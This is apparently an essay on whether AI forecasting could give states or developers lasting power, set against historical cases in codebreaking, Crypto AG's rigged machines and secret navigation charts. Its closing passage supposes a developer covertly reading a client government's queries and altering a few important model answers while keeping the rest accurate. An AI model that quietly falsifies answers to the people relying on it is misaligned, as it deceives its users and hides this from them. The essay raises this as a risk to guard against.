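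Wider access to the models would let people ask their own questions in private. It would also protect weaker states. Segal warns that AI companies could cut them off from models during a dispute over tax or regulation, but a company can't do that to a government that has already downloaded the weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a cautious release, in which the company kept the weights closed at first and planned to publish them once outsiders had tested the model's safety.

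Outside evaluators could measure a developer's secret lead without requiring it to release its model. They could ask unreleased and public models the same questions about future events, then publish the scores once the answers were known. But a short lead might end before then, and proof of a large one could frighten a rival state into acting first. Accuracy scores also wouldn't show what executives were asking the model, so evaluators would need access to records of its use.

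Trading rules affect whether a forecast can be turned into profit. Regulators could forbid developers to trade on the forecasts of unreleased models or on knowledge of their own launches. Without such a rule, a forecast made from public information would normally count as legitimate research, and trading on it would be allowed. Eric Budish, who helped measure the speed race between traders, has proposed replacing continuous trading with very frequent auctions. These would remove most of the reward for being slightly faster, but traders with more accurate forecasts would still profit from them.

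Mandatory delays could help limit one-off gains from a lead in prediction. American law usually makes companies wait 30 days before completing a large merger, which gives other bidders some time to respond. But bidders who relied on open-weight models might need about 90 days to get one as good as the buyer's. No similar rule can make a government wait before it goes to war.

### The risks of wide access

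Nobody can take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them, and a model that forecasts well may also be good at hacking. In cybersecurity, the lag gives defenders several months to use the best models to fix software before attackers can run equally good ones without restrictions. Defenders would lose that time if a remedy removed the lag.

A government that can't afford many analysts could use a free model to predict which of its citizens will protest. Wider access could make states more equal in power while giving each more power over its own people. If most banks used the same open model, they could also make the same mistake at the same time, a concern also raised about BlackRock's risk-management software, Aladdin.

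Wars wouldn't necessarily become less common if more states had good forecasts, because an imperfect model can make a cautious state bolder, as it did in the dispute over gas revenues.

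## What signals intelligence and navigation charts show

People who think AI prediction could bring lasting power often compare it to signals intelligence (intercepting and reading other people's messages) or to the charts that guided European ships to other continents. Both gave some states knowledge that their rivals lacked. The power those states gained depended on how large the advantage was, what else they needed to use it, how long they kept it to themselves, and how rivals responded.

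### Japan's lowest offer

In November 1921 the main naval powers met in Washington to limit their battleships. The United States proposed that Japan keep 3 tons for every 5 that the United States and Britain each kept. Japan wanted 3.5. An American codebreaking office led by Herbert Yardley, later known as the Black Chamber, had recently broken Japan's diplomatic code. According to the U.S. Army, the office deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. The messages showed that Japan's government would accept 3 if it had to, so the American negotiators held out until Japan gave way.

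The treaty limited the United States to 525,000 tons of battleships in the long term and Japan to 315,000. Japan had wanted 367,500 tons, and the difference equaled one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed. Ferris (2015), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, writes that naval officers on both sides thought this difference might decide whether Japan could fend off the American fleet in a war.

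The NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, credits Yardley's office with helping the United States out-negotiate Japan. Ferris is less sure that the telegrams made the difference. Britain also demanded the lower ratio, *The New York Times* had guessed Japan's limit, and Japan would have fallen much further behind if all three countries had kept building. Japan won limits on American and British bases in the western Pacific. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this left Japan dominant there despite its smaller fleet. The US secretary of state agreed to the limits because he thought Congress would refuse to pay for the bases anyway.

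The United States then failed to build all the ships it was entitled to, and Ferris estimates that the real ratio slipped from 5-5-3 to almost 5-4-3. *SRH 149*, a declassified history of American codebreaking, records that the budget of Yardley's office fell to $25,000 and its staff to six before it closed in 1929. Yardley published its secrets in 1931. Ferris thinks the publicity helped discredit the naval treaties in Japan, along with the liberal politicians who had made them. Japan abandoned the treaties in 1936.

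### Skill without access

In 1921, Britain's codebreakers were better than those of the United States but learned little of importance about the Washington talks. Tokyo sent its key instructions over cables that Britain couldn't tap, and American officials settled their policy in person. An AI developer with the best model but no access to the relevant data would be in a similar position.

Access wasn't always enough either. At a second naval conference, in Geneva in 1927, Britain could read both American and Japanese telegrams, but the talks collapsed because the three countries wanted incompatible things.

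The London conference of 1930 gave Britain's codebreakers their best opportunity. Every delegation's telegrams passed through London, and the codebreakers seem to have read them all. Japan's delegation had split into a civilian faction and a naval one, and each hid its messages from the other. Ferris writes that for several weeks Britain understood the two factions better than they understood each other.

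Robert Craigie, Britain's chief negotiator, used this knowledge to break a deadlock over heavy cruisers. He secretly suggested a compromise to the Japanese: the United States could have 18 heavy cruisers but would delay starting three of them. This gave Japan a better ratio in practice while letting the Americans keep theirs on paper. The Americans accepted it without suspecting that it came from Craigie. Ferris thinks Craigie might have broken the deadlock without the codebreakers, but with much more difficulty.

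Yet Britain gave up more warships than any other country, because its prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, had made large concessions before the conference began. Britain also made a mistake in acting on the intercepts. They showed that Japan's naval leaders opposed the deal, so Britain and the United States put pressure on Tokyo, which only irritated the politicians there who already supported it. Ferris concludes that wisdom matters three times as much as information.

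Britain gained more power from intercepts in the First World War, often without breaking any codes. It controlled many of the world's telegraph cables, and its censors read huge numbers of ordinary business messages. Early in the war, Chicago meatpackers sent 23 million pounds of meat and lard to Denmark, as part of a trade that supplied Germany through neutral countries. Largely because of the intercepts, Britain seized most of these shipments en route and paid for them. This is a good precedent for using AI to map supply chains, because Britain pieced together a larger picture from many messages about trade. But it also needed its navy to stop the ships.

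### What Ultra was worth

Ultra was Britain's code name in the Second World War for intelligence from the enemy's most important ciphers, including those of Germany's Enigma machines. Harry Hinsley worked with the codebreakers at Bletchley Park and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence. In *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992) rejected the claim that Ultra won the war. Ultra contributed little until the spring of 1941, after Britain had already survived the threat of invasion.

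Ultra's clearest effect was in the Atlantic. From June 1941, codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German naval messages quickly enough for convoys to steer around the U-boats. Sinkings fell from 282,000 tons a month to an average of 120,000 in the second half of the year. Hinsley estimated that Ultra saved about 1.5 million tons of shipping, or 350 ships, after allowing for the growing number of U-boats at sea.

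The Allies lost this advantage in early 1942, when the Atlantic U-boats changed to a cipher that Bletchley couldn't read until December. When the U-boats returned to the convoy routes that autumn, Allied losses rose sharply. By March 1943, Bletchley could read the messages again, but there were so many U-boats that convoys could no longer avoid them. The Allies won that spring with more escort ships, better radar and aircraft that could reach the middle of the ocean. Ultra made those forces much more effective, but couldn't have replaced them.

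The Germans also had an intelligence advantage from January to June 1942, when they read the reports of the American military attaché in Cairo. These reports helped General Erwin Rommel's army advance towards Egypt. Hinsley thinks Ultra stopped Rommel from reaching Cairo that summer, but he thinks Britain's advantage of about five to one in tanks and aircraft mattered more than Ultra at the battle of El Alamein in October.

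Hinsley's estimate of how much Ultra shortened the war depends on a chain of events that didn't happen. He reasoned that without Ultra, Rommel would have taken Egypt, and the Allies would have needed at least another year to clear North Africa. The U-boats would also have sunk more of the ships carrying troops and supplies to Britain. He thought the Allies might then have had to delay the Normandy invasion from 1944 until 1946.

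There are other estimates of how much Ultra shortened the war. British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* gives his personal view as one to two years, while BBC's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* cites two to four years from an official history. Any estimate depends on what each country would have done without Ultra. The Allies might have moved ships from the Pacific, the Soviet Union might have defeated Germany alone, and the United States had an atomic bomb by the summer of 1945. Hinsley accepted that nobody could work out all these possibilities. His account is therefore much better evidence that Ultra mattered in particular campaigns than that it shortened the war by a specific number of years.

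Ferris told the BBC that Bletchley hastened victory, but not necessarily by as much as some estimates suggest. He also pointed out that Germany was ahead in codebreaking early in the war because Britain protected its own messages badly. Codebreaking is less useful to a state whose own messages are poorly protected.

### Losing with the enemy's plans in hand

In May 1941 Germany invaded the Greek island of Crete by air. *Overview*, a page on the New Zealand government site NZHistory, suggests that defenders may never have known more about an enemy's intentions before a battle. The defenders also had far more troops on the island than the Germans expected, but they lost it in twelve days.

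The defenders had few heavy weapons and almost no aircraft. Their commander, Bernard Freyberg, wanted to make the airfields unusable, but his superiors forbade it because they hoped to send planes later. On the first night, the battalion guarding the airfield at Maleme withdrew from the hill above it after its commander wrongly concluded that the Germans had overrun two of his companies. German transport planes began landing reinforcements there the next evening.

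Historians still argue about whether Freyberg misread the intelligence. Some say that he misunderstood an Ultra message, expected an attack from the sea and delayed the counter-attack at Maleme. NZHistory's *The Controversies* calls this too simple, since the counter-attack was small and might have failed even if it had started on time. The Spectator's *The truth about Crete* (1991), a letter from Freyberg's son, maintains that Freyberg understood the warning but that his superior, General Archibald Wavell, wouldn't let him act on it. Commanders generally had to avoid any move that might show the Germans that Britain was reading their messages. The intelligence was also open to interpretation because, according to NZHistory, it did not reveal how the Germans would divide their strength between sea and air.

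The military historian John Keegan used Crete in a 2003 book to argue that in combat "willpower always counts for more than foreknowledge". Warner, in *Intelligence in War*, a review of that book for the CIA's journal, objects that no working historian of intelligence thinks otherwise, and that Keegan ignores the intelligence national leaders use to choose policies. The second objection matters more for AI, because a forecast might stop a government from starting a war it would lose, and evidence from battles can't measure how valuable that is.

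Foreknowledge did increase Germany's losses, although Germany still won. The defenders killed so many paratroopers that Germany never again attempted an airborne assault on that scale. A good forecast may therefore weaken an opponent even when it can't prevent the opponent from winning.

### Selling codes to other governments

The longest-lasting advantage in signals intelligence came from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company and rigged many of its machines so they could read customers' messages. Germany ended its involvement in 1993, while the CIA stayed until 2018. Greg Miller revealed the full story in *The Washington Post* in 2020, drawing on a classified CIA history.

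More than 120 countries bought the machines. In the 1980s, messages encrypted on them made up about 40% of the foreign government messages that American codebreakers decoded.

Reading intercepted messages didn't always let the United States control events. Iran held American diplomats hostage for 444 days from 1979 to 1981, even though intercepts let the director of the National Security Agency answer about 85% of President Jimmy Carter's questions about how Iran's leaders were reacting.

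The intercepts were more useful to a country that could act on them. During the 1982 Falklands War, the United States passed Britain information from Argentina's Crypto AG machines. Ferris told the BBC that he didn't think Britain could have won without GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, which could tell commanders within hours what orders Argentine forces had received. But Britain also had to send a fleet 8,000 miles to use that information.

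Customers were slow to protect themselves. After the war, Argentina suspected that its machines weren't secure, but it kept buying after a company representative said the Americans had probably broken only an old voice scrambler. Iran became suspicious in 1986, when President Ronald Reagan revealed too much about intercepted Libyan messages, but it didn't arrest a Crypto AG salesman until 1992. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. The scheme therefore gave the United States a much greater advantage over smaller countries, including some of its allies, than over its main rivals.

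### Secret charts

Portugal and Spain kept official master charts and added new discoveries as their ships returned. Spain's chart, the Padrón Real, dates from the early sixteenth century. Pilots were supposed to use approved copies and report any errors, so each voyage could improve the charts for the next. In 1504 King Manuel of Portugal banned charts that showed the African coast beyond roughly the Congo.

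Historians disagree about how well this secrecy worked. Jaime Cortesão argued in the 1920s that Portugal had a systematic policy of hiding its discoveries, which would explain why so few early charts survive. Bailey Diffie replied in 1969 that foreigners lived and worked throughout Portugal's maritime trade, and that missing documents don't prove anyone hid them. Mapmakers also changed employers. Diogo Ribeiro, a Portuguese mapmaker, made some of the best surviving versions of Spain's master chart. Spain also gave fine maps to foreign dignitaries, partly to advertise its territorial claims.

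Some Portuguese information certainly leaked. In 1502 Alberto Cantino, an agent of the Duke of Ferrara, paid 12 gold ducats for a map made in Lisbon that showed newly explored coasts in Brazil, Africa and Asia. The duke had no ocean-going fleet, so he couldn't use it to reach India. But similar information soon spread through other maps, and the German mapmaker Martin Waldseemüller used it in a printed world map in 1507.

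Portugal had the sea route around Africa to Asia almost to itself for nearly a century after Vasco da Gama reached India in 1498. If its charts leaked so early, other factors must have mattered more than secrecy. Besides charts, a rival needed large ships, experienced pilots, money for a voyage of two years or more, and a way to deal with Portuguese forts. Dutch merchants also had less reason to sail to Asia while they could buy its spices in Lisbon, until wars and embargoes made that trade unreliable in the late sixteenth century.

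Jan Huygen van Linschoten, a Dutchman who had worked for the archbishop of Goa, copied Portuguese sailing directions and published them in 1595 and 1596. Cornelis de Houtman used them on the first Dutch voyage to Java. Only about a third of the sailors came home, but the voyage proved that the Dutch could trade there directly, and in 1598 alone 22 Dutch ships set out for Asia. But the Portuguese had a fort at Malacca, which controlled the main strait to the Spice Islands, and it let them hold the city until 1641, 45 years after the directions were published.

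The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, tried to keep its charts secret. Its captains used handwritten copies and had to return them after each voyage. In 1611 Hendrik Brouwer found that ships could catch strong westerly winds far south of Africa, then turn north for Java. This route cut the journey from about a year to about six months. An English captain followed it in 1620. Two years later the *Tryall*, also English, turned north too late and sank off Western Australia.

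The Dutch East India Company kept most of its charts of Asian waters out of print until 1753, so they stayed secret far longer than its faster sailing route. Rivals could see that Dutch ships were arriving sooner and could learn why from sailors. The company's control of nutmeg depended more on force than on charts. In 1621 it conquered the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg, and killed, enslaved or drove out most of the inhabitants.

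### Charts in exchange for logs

Matthew Fontaine Maury, an officer in the US Navy, took the opposite approach. In the 1840s he began collecting records of winds and currents from old ships' logs and using them to recommend routes. He gave his charts free to captains who agreed to send him records of their voyages. As more captains used the charts, he received more data and could improve them. Rosenbach and Mansted describe a similar loop between data and products at technology companies.

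In 1848 a ship that followed Maury's advice sailed from Baltimore to Rio de Janeiro in 38 days instead of the usual 55. By the early 1850s, according to Maury, ships with his charts averaged under 150 days from New York to San Francisco, down from more than 180. Faster ships and better captains probably explain some of the drop, since the California gold rush had created great demand for speed. In 1853 ten countries agreed to keep weather records in a common form.

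Maury's wind charts brought him data and fame, but they gave the United States no lasting monopoly because foreign ships could use them too. Although the charts had no effect on the winds, they made the captains who used them more predictable, so their ships were easier to find. During the American Civil War, Raphael Semmes, captain of the Confederate warship *Alabama*, caught Union merchant ships by waiting where the usual routes met.

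### The navigation clock

Pruet and colleagues compare AI to the marine chronometer, which let navigators find a ship's longitude by comparing local time with the time at a known place. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a clock error of four minutes puts the calculated longitude off by one degree, or about 111 kilometres at the equator. On a voyage to Jamaica in 1761 and 1762, John Harrison's clock was off by about five seconds after 81 days, an error of about 2 kilometres.

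Britain didn't keep this advantage to itself for long. The government made Harrison explain the clock before paying him more of the reward, and it published the design in 1767. French clockmakers were already building their own. Sailors without a chronometer could also work out their longitude from the Moon's position, using tables that Britain published every year. Early chronometers were so expensive that the Royal Navy didn't routinely issue them until the 1820s.

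Pruet and colleagues give no example to support their claim that the chronometer extended the reach of European navies. Portugal had captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, long before the chronometer was invented. Their other claim, that AI's most important effects will probably be indirect, fits the history better. Surveyors used chronometers to make more accurate charts, which later captains could use even if they had no chronometer.

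### The cases side by side

| Case | Advantage | What else its holder needed | How long it was exclusive | How rivals responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1921–22 | At most one and a half battleships | Bargaining strength and money for ships | One conference | Japan left the treaties in 1936 |
| Ultra | One to four years off the war, on disputed estimates | Ships, aircraft and troops | About four years, with gaps | Germany changed ciphers but kept using Enigma |
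| Crypto AG | Secret messages of many governments | Customers' trust, and the means to act | 48 years | Many kept buying, but the main rivals never bought |
| Portuguese charts | A sea route to Asia | Ships, money and forts | Leaks by 1502, published directions by 1596 | They bought, copied and printed the information |
| Dutch company charts | About six months off a voyage | Ships, forts and armed force | Nine years for the route, much longer for the charts | The English copied the route |
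| Maury's charts | Weeks off a voyage | Captains willing to share logs | Never | They joined the exchange |
| Chronometer | Longitude to within a few kilometres | Ships and good charts | A few years at most | They built their own or used the Moon |

None of these advantages let one state overrule all the others. The cases support the smaller claim that better information can help those who already have the means to use it, sometimes a great deal.

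### A decoded order and a forecast

A decoded instruction can justify a risk that a less certain forecast can't. Suppose that at Washington, the United States would have gained 10 by holding out for the lower ratio if Japan was willing to accept it, but lost 40 if the talks collapsed. The expected gain from holding out is 10p − 40(1 − p), where p is the chance that Japan would accept, so it is positive only when p is above 80%. If an AI forecast put p at 70%, holding out would have an expected loss of 5, and the United States should have compromised. If a decoded telegram raised p to 95%, holding out would have an expected gain of 7.5.

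Signals intelligence shows how valuable a rival's secrets can be, but it doesn't show that AI can infer them from public facts. The closest example is the First World War blockade, and even there the censors read what merchants had written rather than inferring it.

Intercepts can be ambiguous too. In spring 1942, American codebreakers learned that Japan planned to attack "AF", but analysts disagreed about where that was. To test whether it was Midway, they had the base there report, without encryption, that its water plant had broken down. Soon a Japanese message mentioned that AF was short of water. Arena Magazine's *Always Listening* (2026) argues that AI's users should test their interpretations in the same way. This is good advice, but the Americans could check their guess only because they could read Japan's messages, and it is hard to find a similar check when an AI system has guessed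 what a cabinet thinks.

A confident forecast can discourage people from looking for facts. In 1973 Israel had secret listening devices on Egyptian communications in Sinai. Its intelligence chief, Eli Zeira, was convinced that Egypt wouldn't attack, and kept the devices switched off in the weeks before the war except for one ten-hour period. An AI forecast that a rival was very unlikely to attack could similarly lead an agency short of money or staff to gather less intelligence.

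### Coastlines, codes and voters

A coastline doesn't move when someone maps it, so a chart stays accurate however many people use it. The closest AI equivalent is a map of mines, ports and factories, which take years to build. The comparison fails for voters and traders, because they can respond to a prediction and make it wrong.

Codebreaking is closer to predicting an opponent than navigation charts are, but a government that suspects someone is reading its messages can change its cipher, as Germany's navy did. Habits that a model has learned to predict may be harder to change than a cipher, especially if the government has good reasons for them. An advantage from prediction could therefore fade more slowly than one from a broken code. But codebreakers know when they have lost access because the messages turn into nonsense, whereas a model can keep producing plausible forecasts after its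 target has changed, and its owner may notice only when a forecast fails badly.

### Copying a chart and renting a model

Portugal had to give its charts to the pilots who used them, and anyone who copied a chart had everything on it. An AI developer can let millions of people use a model without giving them its weights, so a closed model wouldn't be exposed to leaks in the same way. A thief could still steal the weights, though, and rivals can train their own models on the model's answers.

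Rivals may also reach the same result independently. Pruet and colleagues mention that GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography, a way to send coded messages without first sharing a secret key, and hid it for years. Outside researchers later discovered it on their own. Other AI developers can also build a similar model without copying the original, and the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading ones. Portugal's century of near-monopoly is therefore poor evidence that an AI lead would last for decades.

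Crypto AG is a better precedent for renting out a model. A government that relies on a foreign developer's model can't fully inspect it. The developer could read the government's questions, or alter a few important answers while keeping the rest accurate, and the government might not find out for years. This would give the developer, or the country that controls it, an advantage that could outlast its lead in forecasting. The advantage would be greatest over countries without their own model, and smallest over a rival such as China that could build one.
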